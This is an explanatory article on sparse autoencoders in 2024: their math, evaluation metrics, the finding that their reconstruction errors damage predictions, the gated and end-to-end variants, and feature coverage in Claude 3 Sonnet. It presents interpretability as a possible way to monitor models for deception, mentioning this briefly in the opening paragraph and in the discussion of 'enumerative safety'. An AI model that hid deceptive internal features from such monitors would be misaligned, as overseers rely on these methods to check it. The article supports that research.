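# Warning signs about sparse autoencoders in 2024

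## Sparse autoencoders and the hopes for them at the start of 2024

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a larger one. It takes a list of numbers from inside a language model that is partway through processing some text, and builds an approximate copy of that list by adding together a few components from a large learned stock. Each component is meant to correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or legal language. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms people can follow. By early 2024 they had become one of its leading tools. Much of the interest came from AI safety, because a developer who could read a model's internal state might check it for signs of deception instead of relying on what the model writes.

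### Activations, the residual stream and single neurons

A transformer, the standard kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Most SAE work concerns the residual stream, a running vector that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its output back, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

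Most neurons in a transformer's MLP layers (the blocks that process each token separately) don't stand for a single concept, which makes it hard to explain the model by cataloguing them one at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a unit monosemantic if it responds to only one recognisable concept. Single coordinates of the residual stream are no easier to interpret. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is little reason to expect any particular coordinate to mean anything.

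### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons starts from the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts present. The explanation then adds superposition, the claim that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

This is possible because the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions *n*, although only *n* directions can be exactly at right angles. The nearly perpendicular directions overlap a little, so the presence of one concept looks like the faint presence of several others. This interference does little harm if concepts are rare, because two overlapping concepts seldom occur together.

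*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks trained to compress five artificial features of varying importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The researchers thought it "very unclear" how much of this would carry over to real networks.

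If it does carry over, reading a concept means finding its direction, and nobody has a list of directions to start from. Rarity helps here too, because a long vector that is mostly zeros can often be recovered from a shorter one computed from it, which is not possible in general. Mathematicians study this problem as compressed sensing. Learning the directions as well as how much of each is present is called sparse dictionary learning, and an SAE is an approximate way of doing it that takes little compute.

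### The architecture and the training loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for each of its units, which are called latents:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent either fires with some positive strength or stays silent. The decoder then adds up the directions of the latents that fired, each in proportion to its strength:

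$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. There are usually many more latents than dimensions. One set from early 2024, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, was trained on 300 million tokens and has about 25,000 latents for a residual stream of 768 dimensions, a factor of 32.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

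$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The decoder directions normally have length one, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. The method's main attraction is that it uses no human labels, so it might find concepts that nobody thought to look for. But this also means that nothing in the loss measures whether the directions are meaningful.

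The penalty in the formula is the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' strengths. Researchers want to minimise L0, the number of latents that fire, but a count has no slope for gradient-based training to follow, so they penalise L1 instead. This also pushes all strengths towards zero, including those that should be large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a 2024 OpenAI paper by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, applied a method called TopK to language models. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest latents on each token.

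In an invented example of the arithmetic, a model has a two-dimensional residual stream and an SAE with three latents, which fire for French, law and cooking. Their decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions with a bias of −0.5 each, and the decoder bias is zero. A token from a French legal text has activation (4, 3).

- French: 4 × 1 + 3 × 0 − 0.5 = 3.5, so the latent fires.
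- Law: 4 × 0 + 3 × 1 − 0.5 = 2.5, so it fires as well.
- Cooking: 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero.

The reconstruction is 3.5 × (1, 0) + 2.5 × (0, 1) = (3.5, 2.5). It is off by 0.5 in each coordinate, so the squared error is 0.5. L0 is 2. L1 is 6, so with $\lambda$ = 0.1 the loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.1.

Reconstruction alone could not have picked out this description. Strengths of 4, 3 and 0 rebuild (4, 3) perfectly, but so do 3.4, 3.8 and 1, along with infinitely many other combinations. The penalty favors the first combination because its strengths sum to 7, while those of the second sum to 8.2. The method therefore depends on the assumption that the sparsest description is also the one the model uses.

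Interference appears when the text changes. A token that is only French, with activation (4, 0), gives the cooking latent a value of 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9, which is a false positive. Lowering that latent's bias from −0.5 to −2.4 removes the false positive, but the latent then also fails to activate on a real mention of cooking with a strength of 2.

### How researchers measure an SAE

Mean squared error is the squared reconstruction error averaged over many activations. It depends on the scale of the activations, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average activation. The variance explained is one minus that ratio. In the example, if the average activation is zero, the baseline's error is 4² + 3² = 25 and the SAE explains 98% of the variance.

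L0, averaged over tokens, is the standard measure of sparsity. Sparsity trades off against reconstruction, because letting more latents fire makes the input easier to reconstruct. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) varied the penalty weight and got a smooth tradeoff curve, with no bend to mark a natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence against a single correct sparse decomposition, though they wanted many more experiments before saying so firmly.

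Researchers also measure how the SAE's reconstruction affects the model's behaviour, which neither number captures. They run the model on text, replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The model's next-token prediction loss with this replacement is called the downstream loss. It can be high even when the squared error is small, if the error lies along a direction that later layers use heavily. A common variant, loss recovered, compares the increase in loss with the increase caused by setting the activation to zero. Zeroing the activation harms predictions so much that even poor reconstructions can score well by comparison.

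Downstream loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, while KL divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens with and without the swap. If the untouched model gives token $t$ probability $p(t)$ and the model with the swap gives it $q(t)$, the divergence is $\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

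### Latents and features

The literature uses the word "feature" carelessly. Bricken and colleagues use it for the units of an SAE. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses it both for those units and for the meaningful concepts that the language model represents. "The SAE found a deception feature" can therefore mean that a unit of the SAE fires on text about deception, or it can mean something much stronger, that the model itself represents deception and the SAE has located the representation.

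Cunningham and colleagues distinguished unknown "network features" from learned "dictionary features" in their mathematics. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use the clearest terms, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a unit of the SAE a "latent" and a property that the language model computes a "feature". A latent may capture a feature, part of one, several or none.

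Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three in their toy-model paper. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this was slightly circular. Defining a feature as any function of the input is too broad, since that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Defining it as any property that humans understand is too narrow, since a model that predicts protein structure may use chemistry that we don't yet know.

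### The 2023 papers and the rush that followed

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had proposed SAEs as a way to undo superposition in an interim report, and two papers in the autumn of 2023 argued for the method at greater length, using language models. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To judge the latents in bulk, they used an automated interpretability score. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of when a latent fires, GPT-3.5 used only that explanation to predict its firing on other text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real firing. The latents scored higher than single coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by principal and independent component analysis. This advantage was clear in early layers but had almost gone by the last one. They also found that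 replacing the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, the exponential of its loss, from 25 to 40.

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied an even simpler model, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, and focused on an SAE with 4,096 latents. One author scored latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. Scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and the median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. Substituting the SAE's output preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction. The team then repeated the exercise on a second transformer trained from a different random start. The typical latent had a close counterpart there, with a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

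The accompanying announcement, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, said the main remaining obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". This was a strong claim to base on a one-layer transformer, though the results on Pythia gave it some support.

Other groups quickly took up SAEs. In a spring 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic science on them. The team also noted that a language model has no ground truth to check an SAE against, a difficulty that persisted. Researchers in the winter 2023–24 cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, a training scheme for newcomers to the field, extended the method to attention layers, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Their report, *Attention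 SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, describes finding interpretable latents in every layer and expresses optimism about going further. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse latents, lists SAEs for GPT-2 small from Joseph Bloom in February 2024, Apollo Research in May and OpenAI in June. By June, Anthropic had also trained SAEs with millions of latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI had done the same on GPT-4.

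### Five hopes

Several different expectations travelled together under the claim that SAEs "work", and an SAE could meet one of them while failing the rest.

The most basic hope was that latents would be faithful, meaning that they would describe the computation the model actually performs. Training does not ensure this. The loss does not depend on what later layers do with an activation, so a latent could track a pattern in the text that the model never uses. To test faithfulness, Bricken and colleagues switched individual latents off and checked which predictions got worse, forced latents on and read the resulting text, and trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, where the latents that responded to more than a single token made little sense. The results supported faithfulness for the latents they examined. But the researchers stayed agnostic about whether models are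 in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

Safety researchers also wanted a complete list of a model's features. Elhage and colleagues had argued that such a list would let researchers say that certain kinds of mechanism do not exist in the model, which is a far stronger claim than that nobody has found any. Cunningham and colleagues called this ambition "enumerative safety" and described it as a dream. A list that lacks only the feature for deceiving the user offers no guarantee about deception. Bricken and colleagues wrote that the question they were least able to answer was how much of even a one-layer model their latents covered.

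Another hope was that latents would be atomic, meaning that they could not be broken down into smaller meaningful parts. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features". Their own results complicated this hope, because an SAE with 512 latents had one for base64 (a way of encoding data as text), while an SAE with 4,096 had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. They called this feature splitting and interpreted it as the larger SAE giving a finer view.

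Some researchers still defend the idea of atoms. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved that if activations are sparse sums of atoms and the inputs are varied enough, any smaller dictionary that describes all the activations exactly must use at least twice as many entries on some inputs. They also found that about 70% of the latents in SAEs of size 4,096 had matches in every larger SAE they trained, up to size 131,072. They trained these SAEs on embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison, so the result may not hold for models that generate text.

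A latent used as an alarm needs both specificity (when the latent fires, the concept is present) and sensitivity (when the concept is present, the latent fires). Bricken and colleagues measured both for a latent that detects Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. Its sensitivity was weaker. It missed the common prefix "al-", on which a different latent for Arabic script fired instead. They put more effort into measuring specificity because it was better evidence against polysemanticity, but misses may matter more for a safety monitor.

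Finally, SAEs were supposed to be useful. In its announcement, Anthropic hoped to monitor and steer models "from the inside", where steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations along a chosen direction. An SAE's usefulness depends on the alternatives. The 2023 papers compared the interpretability of SAEs mainly with that of neurons and generic decompositions, which are weak baselines for many practical tasks. Someone who already knows which concept to look for can collect labelled examples and train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads that one concept from the activations, with a tiny fraction of the computation. To be useful, an SAE has to beat the probe or do something a probe cannot, such as reveal a concept that nobody had thought to label.

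## Early 2024: reconstructions that damaged the model's predictions

Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2 February 2024) announced twelve SAEs, one for each layer of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Bloom described their reconstruction scores as pretty good. Replacing the real activation with one SAE's reconstruction raised the model's next-token loss from about 3.3 to between 3.32 at the first layer and 3.57 at the last.

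One commenter thought this was a lot, and recalled that a rise of 0.3 was roughly the gap between Pythia 410M and Pythia 2.8B, a model from the same open family about seven times larger. A single SAE caused this rise. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several SAEs at once, and their errors could add up, possibly faster than linearly.

Another commenter guessed that the comparison was about right but warned against taking it literally, because the two losses came from different datasets and different ways of splitting text into tokens. Bloom agreed and proposed rewording the claim to say that the scores were pretty good compared with the team's previous results. Bloom had likened SAEs to DNA sequencing, and now added that a sequence with only one or two wrong base pairs can kill the bacterium that receives it.

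The release's figures suggest that reconstruction error predicts this damage poorly. The SAE at layer 3 explained 97% of the variance and gave a loss of 3.48, while the one at layer 9 explained 92% but gave a lower loss of 3.45. Depth may partly explain this, since an error at layer 3 passes through more of the model before reaching the output.

A second researcher re-ran the evaluation and got far worse numbers, including a loss of 6.45 for the SAE at layer 1. Logan Riggs, who also worked on SAEs, traced the difference to passage length. Bloom had trained and tested the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, and the second evaluation used longer ones, on which the reconstructions were much worse. When both evaluations used 128 tokens, the results agreed. The second researcher's own SAEs for Pythia-70M still worked on longer passages, probably because GPT-2 learns a separate embedding for each position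 in the text and Pythia does not.

### Whether the damage matters

Participants in the thread also disagreed about whether this damage mattered. One argued that people could monitor a model, steer it or explain its behaviour on a narrow task without a reconstruction that can replace the activation on all text. The critic who had raised the Pythia comparison replied that without such a reconstruction, there was little reason to believe the latents were the variables the model computes with.

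The critic argued that good reconstruction scores are easy to get on a narrow slice of text. In the extreme case, declaring a single token's whole activation to be one latent gives a perfect reconstruction but teaches nobody anything. The critic reasoned that a model has to use general algorithms across many kinds of text, so an SAE that captured those algorithms should reconstruct well across all of it. The critic considered this a minimum requirement that would not be enough to justify trust. The other participant doubted that there was a compact set of general algorithms to find, because a large model might owe its abilities to a huge number of narrow heuristics.

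A small test from the same thread gives some support to each of them. It used one attention head, which attended to the name "Mary" and not to "John". Keeping only the three strongest latents of the reconstruction preserved this pattern. When "Martha" replaced "John", preserving it took more than three latents. So a rough reconstruction may be enough for coarse distinctions but not for fine ones, which a safety application may well depend on.

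An average loss can't show which abilities suffer. Later that February, Evan Anders argued in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) for testing models with reconstructed activations on established benchmarks to find out which kinds of tasks the SAEs degrade.

### How the "loss recovered" score flatters an SAE

Many reports at the time gave loss recovered instead of the loss itself. If $L$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ its loss with the reconstruction, and $L_0$ its loss with the activation set to zero, the score is

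$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\mathrm{SAE}} - L}{L_0 - L} = \frac{L_0 - L_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{L_0 - L}$$

Suppose the normal loss is 2, the SAE raises it to 3, and zeroing the activation raises it to 13. The SAE's score is 10/11, or 91%, which looks excellent. But raising the loss from 2 to 3 lowers the probability the model gives the correct token from about 13.5% to about 5% (taking the geometric mean), a drop of more than 60%.

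Zeroing the residual stream partway through the model inflates the denominator because it destroys everything the model has computed so far, including the identity of the current token. The zeroed model in this example has a loss of 13, which is worse than the 10.8 it would get by assigning equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens. Against the same baseline, Bloom's last-layer SAE would score 97%, even though it raised the loss from 3.3 to 3.57.

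Scores from different parts of a model aren't comparable either. Zeroing the output of one attention layer removes only that layer's contribution, so the loss might rise from 2 to just 2.5. An SAE that adds 0.1 to the loss would then score 80%, while an SAE on the residual stream that adds the same amount would score 99%. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* reported "often recovering more than 80% of the loss", but readers need the two losses behind that figure to judge how much the SAEs harmed the model's predictions. The same is true of the 98.2% that OpenAI reported in June for an SAE on GPT-4.

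### Gurnee's comparison with random errors

Any imperfect reconstruction will do some harm, so a rise in loss is hard to interpret without knowing how much harm to expect. Wes Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, posted on 29 March, supplied a yardstick. For each activation $x$, Gurnee measured how far the reconstruction lay from it, a distance $\varepsilon$, and then picked a random vector at exactly the same distance:

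$$\lVert x_{\mathrm{random}} - x \rVert_2 = \lVert x_{\mathrm{SAE}} - x \rVert_2 = \varepsilon$$

Both vectors have the same squared error, and therefore the same reconstruction term in the training loss. If that term measured how much an error affects the model's predictions, the two vectors should damage those predictions about equally.

Gurnee ran Bloom's SAEs on 2 million tokens, in 16,000 passages of 128, and measured the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions after substituting either the SAE's reconstruction or the random vector. For the residual stream, the reconstruction gave a divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as the random vector's, depending on the layer. The increase in loss was also two to four times as large. Histograms of the divergence showed the whole distribution shifted upwards, so a few outliers could not explain the averages.

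Gurnee also tried substitutes that shared other properties with the reconstruction:

| Substitute for the real activation | What it has in common with the reconstruction | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE's reconstruction | Everything | High |
| The reconstruction, rescaled to the real activation's length | Direction | Slightly higher still |
| A random vector at the same distance | Size of the error | Much lower |
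| A random vector at the same angle to the real activation | Angle | Much lower |
| The real activation, rescaled to the reconstruction's length | Length | Almost zero |

Compounding across tokens did not explain why the SAE's errors did more damage than random ones. In the main experiment Gurnee replaced the activation at every token in the passage. If the SAE made the same kind of mistake at each token, the mistakes could reinforce one another, whereas random errors would tend to cancel. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation only at the 32nd token and followed the predictions for the next 16 tokens, averaging over 16,000 passages. Every substitution did less damage than before, but the SAE's still did more than twice as much as the random one, both at that token and at the next (except at the next token in layer 11).

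A further test in layer 6 compared each reconstruction with 500 random vectors for the same token, in case a single random draw had happened to do unusually little damage. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, but many others did far more.

Gurnee could not find what distinguished the bad cases. Tokens that were troublesome at one layer tended to be troublesome at others, but they had no obvious theme, and rare tokens were no worse than common ones.

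The effect was much smaller for SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, where the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected this because replacing one layer's output disturbs the model far less than replacing the whole residual stream.

Gurnee concluded from these results that SAEs make systematic errors, and that reducing reconstruction error further might not make them more faithful. A few weeks later, in *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*, Anthropic's Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues called the training loss "a useful proxy" for SAE quality, while acknowledging that no gold standard existed. These positions are compatible, because the training loss may rank SAEs of the same type correctly even if they all share a fault it doesn't measure.

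Gurnee also wanted KL divergence to replace loss recovered as a standard measure, because loss recovered ignores changes to the probability of every token except the correct one. KL divergence includes those changes. Some may be noise that an SAE doesn't need to preserve, which favors loss recovered, but changes among very unlikely tokens barely affect KL divergence because it weights each token by the probability the original model gave it.

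### Shrinkage and gated SAEs

Gurnee's rescaling controls were aimed at an already known fault called shrinkage, in which the L1 penalty makes active latents weaker than they should be.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for a single latent. If the true strength is $a$ and the SAE uses strength $f$, the loss is

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a latent that should fire at 4 fires at 3.95, and one that should fire at 0.1 fires at 0.05. Both lose 0.05, which is little for the strong latent but half the weak one's activation. The reconstructed vector is too short overall.

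Shortening the real activation to the reconstruction's length hardly changed the model's predictions, and stretching the reconstruction back to the proper length made them slightly worse. Gurnee therefore ruled out shrinkage as the cause of the damage and attributed it to the reconstruction's direction. The evidence is convincing for overall length, but shrinkage also changes the direction slightly, because it reduces weak latents proportionally more than strong ones. Rescaling the whole vector can't undo that, so some of the directional error could still have come from the penalty. For the attention SAEs, the change in length did account for a larger share of the gap, though this varied by layer.

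Google DeepMind researchers offered a repair that spring, the gated SAE. An ordinary encoder uses one calculation to decide both whether a latent fires and how strongly. A gated SAE separates the two:

$$f(x) = \mathbf{1}[g(x) > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(m(x))$$

Here $g$ is the gate, which switches each latent on or off, $m$ sets each latent's strength, and $\odot$ multiplies the two latent by latent. The penalty applies only to the gate, so making $m$ too small does not reduce the penalty.

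The on-off switch is hard to train because a step from 0 to 1 has no slope for training to follow. The designers therefore added a second reconstruction task, in which the gate's own values, passed through a ReLU and a frozen copy of the decoder, must also rebuild the activation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, one of the designers, explained in a discussion of the method that ordinary training with an L1 penalty seems to teach an encoder well enough which latents should be on, even though it shrinks their values. The second task trains the gate in the same way to determine which latents are on, and their strengths are computed separately.

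In tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs removed shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. But if Gurnee's controls were right, shrinkage had caused little of the damage in the residual stream, so removing it left most of that damage in place.

### Whether random noise was a fair comparison

Gurnee listed several possible causes. Some features may be active on so many tokens that a sparsity penalty makes the SAE less likely to represent them. For example, GPT-2 small's information about a token's position in the text takes up about 20 dimensions, so reconstructing it accurately could require 20 active latents. Bloom's first-layer SAE averaged only 12 active latents in total. Features may also come in nested families. Text about Central Park is also about New York City, New York State and the United States, and a sparse description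 may drop some of these. The SAEs might also have needed more training.

The first item on the list, though, was that the random vectors were a bad baseline. If the model uses only 500 of an activation space's 1,000 dimensions, a random error spreads over all 1,000, so half of its squared length falls in dimensions the model ignores. An SAE's errors lie mostly in the dimensions the model uses. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error's length, so an SAE error would increase it about twice as much as a random error of the same size, a ratio of 2. A ratio of 4.5 would require the model to ignore nearly four-fifths of its dimensions, or at least to be much less sensitive to them.

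Logan Riggs described a partial replication in a comment under the post. He tested the attention and MLP outputs of the first two layers in GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, and matched the random vectors to the SAE's reconstruction by angle instead of distance. For the attention output of GPT-2's first layer, he got the opposite result. Random changes did very large damage, while the SAE's divergence was 0.46. That layer turned out to be unusually fragile. Riggs thought both results were probably correct and suggested that SAEs might do less damage than random noise when the reconstruction is poor but more when it is close, which is the case that matters more. The replication did not address Gurnee's main claim, because Riggs had not yet tested the residual stream.

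In October, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated Gurnee's analysis on the residual stream with random directions that better resemble the ones the model uses. For the direction of the error, they used the difference between two real activations from unrelated tokens. If the linear representation hypothesis is right and activations are sums of feature directions, this difference is a random mixture of genuine features, each weighted by how much stronger it is in one activation than in the other. They also made a synthetic version, using the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The two versions gave similar results.

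They confirmed Gurnee's original finding that SAE errors did far more damage than random errors spread evenly over all directions. Most of this gap disappeared when they compared SAE errors with the realistic baselines instead. At layer 6, almost none of it remained at any SAE sparsity level they tested. The match was less close at other layers, and they didn't explain why. They no longer considered the errors pathologically large. However, they averaged their results over about 2 million tokens in one small model, so their evidence doesn't rule out the unusually damaging errors that Gurnee had seen at individual tokens.

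This reply answers one of the two complaints from early 2024, that SAE errors are unexpectedly harmful for their size. The complaint about Bloom's release still stands, because a better baseline does not lower the loss with the SAE in place. The new comparison is also unfavorable to SAEs, since it means that the error does as much harm as adding a random mix of concepts from other text. One would expect something like this if the error contained real features that the SAE had failed to learn, and *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* soon found that about half of the error vector is a linear function of the activation.

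Other work on GPT-2 from that autumn suggests that real activations also have some structure that a collection of SAE latents misses. A real activation is surrounded by a plateau, a region where small changes to the activation barely affect the model's output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested artificial activations built by adding latents together. These behaved more like real activations when they matched the statistical and geometric properties of real combinations of latents, but they still had no plateaus.

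### Training on the model's output

If squared error is the wrong target, an obvious remedy is to train on the model's predictions directly. Dan Braun and colleagues did this in May 2024 with end-to-end SAEs. The reconstruction goes back into the model during training, and the SAE learns to minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the model's predictions without and with the SAE. The loss no longer rewards closeness to the original activation. For a given number of active latents, end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance than ordinary ones do.

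However, an SAE trained end to end might give later layers a vector quite unlike the original that happens to produce the same predictions. Its latents would then describe a computation that the model doesn't normally perform. Pure end-to-end SAEs do have large squared errors despite their low divergence. Braun and colleagues therefore preferred a variant that also penalises differences between the activations of later layers with and without the SAE.

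Lee and Heimersheim tested whether end-to-end latents influence the model more than ordinary ones, as one might expect if training had selected them for their effect on predictions. They took latents that were inactive on a passage, pushed the activation along each latent's decoder direction, and measured the change in output. Latents from every kind of SAE had more effect than a uniformly random direction. But at similar sparsity, around 30 active latents per token, the pure end-to-end SAE's latents had the least effect of the three kinds. The variant's latents also had less effect than ordinary ones when the push was small. Lee and Heimersheim had not expected this, and cautioned that matching SAEs by sparsity may be unfair to the end-to-end kind.

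They also stretched each SAE's error beyond its natural length. With ordinary SAEs, the damage grew much as it did for the realistic random directions. With end-to-end SAEs, it stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. For comparison, two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. Training had made these errors harmless at their normal size, which is useful. But because end-to-end SAEs are trained to achieve low divergence, low divergence is not independent evidence that they are faithful.

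### Living with the error

Later work on circuits, the chains of components that carry out a particular computation, avoided this damage without eliminating the reconstruction errors that caused it. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes the method, which uses transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Replacing every MLP output with a prediction would let the errors build up from layer to layer, as the commenter on Bloom's post had feared. Researchers instead calculate the error on the text they are studying and add it back, which restores the original MLP outputs. The model then predicts as it normally would, but whatever the error term contributes to the answer remains unexplained.

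The mismatch between reconstruction scores and model behaviour persisted in 2026. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal log of one researcher's experiments, covers 36 SAEs trained at three depths and six levels of sparsity on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Measures of reconstruction diverged from the change in the model's loss. The setup was crude, as the researcher acknowledges, and the models were small. But these were TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty and so none of the shrinkage that gated SAEs were built to fix.

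## May and June 2024: missing features and computing costs in Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

An SAE can reconstruct activations well on average and still have no latents for most of the rare concepts a model represents, because a concept that appears once in a hundred million tokens barely affects the average. Templeton and colleagues tried to measure this gap in May 2024, when Anthropic published its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized commercial model. Many of the latents they examined responded to one concept across several languages, and some also responded to pictures of it, even though the team had trained the SAEs only on text. But they also reported that the SAEs had missed many features, and that finding the rest with current methods would take too much computing power.

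### Three SAEs and their dead latents

The team trained SAEs of three sizes on the residual stream halfway through the model. In all three, fewer than 300 latents fired per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

| Latents in the SAE | Share that were dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
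| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

A latent counted as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. Dead latents use computation without contributing anything. They also tend to stay dead, because a latent that never fires has no effect on the reconstruction and so gets no gradient to update it.

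Some of these latents may have been rarely active rather than dead. A latent that fires on average once every 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million.

Dead latents turned out to be largely fixable. In June, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported an SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million latents, of which only 7% were dead by the same definition. They started each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, and they also trained dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. This extra task gave the dead latents a gradient to learn from and increased the computation needed for training by only about 10%. Without such measures, up to 90% of latents died in their experiments. OpenAI's SAE therefore had about 15 million live latents, more than Anthropic's SAE, which was twice the size.

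Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, compared the figure of 300 active latents with a rule of thumb of 20 to 100 for most models. Joseph Bloom replied that the right number was open to debate and might be very high.

### The coverage test

Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts had their own latents by giving the model a short phrase naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and keeping the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any of the explanations identified the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing. An explanation that said "especially Richard Feynman" just barely counted, but one that mentioned him only as an example of a mid-century physicist did not.

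The clearest result came from the London boroughs. Claude could list all 32 when asked, and could name tens of streets in many areas of the city. But in the largest SAE, the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19.

This is good evidence that the SAE was incomplete, because the model clearly had the knowledge. The exact percentage is less certain, because the test would have missed a borough's latent if it was only the sixth strongest on that token or if Claude explained it badly. The model might also represent some boroughs mainly at other layers. Templeton and colleagues suspected that large models spread some features across several layers, and an SAE trained at the middle layer can't properly capture a feature that later layers help to represent.

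### How common a concept has to be

The team then studied what determined whether a concept had its own latent. They chose chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 examples in each category. They used single-word names with few other common meanings, and counted how often each one appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The counts were slightly rough, since a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb.

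Common concepts nearly always had a latent and very rare ones nearly never did. In between, the chance rose along an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of frequency. The larger SAEs reached rarer concepts. For each SAE, the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents:

$$f_{50\%} \lesssim \frac{1}{N_{\mathrm{live}}}$$

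When the researchers rescaled each curve by its SAE's number of live latents, the three nearly coincided.

The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so a concept that appears once every 12 million tokens had slightly better than even odds of having its own latent. By the same rule, a concept that appears once every billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live latents. If 65% of the latents died again, the SAE would need nearly 3 billion in total.

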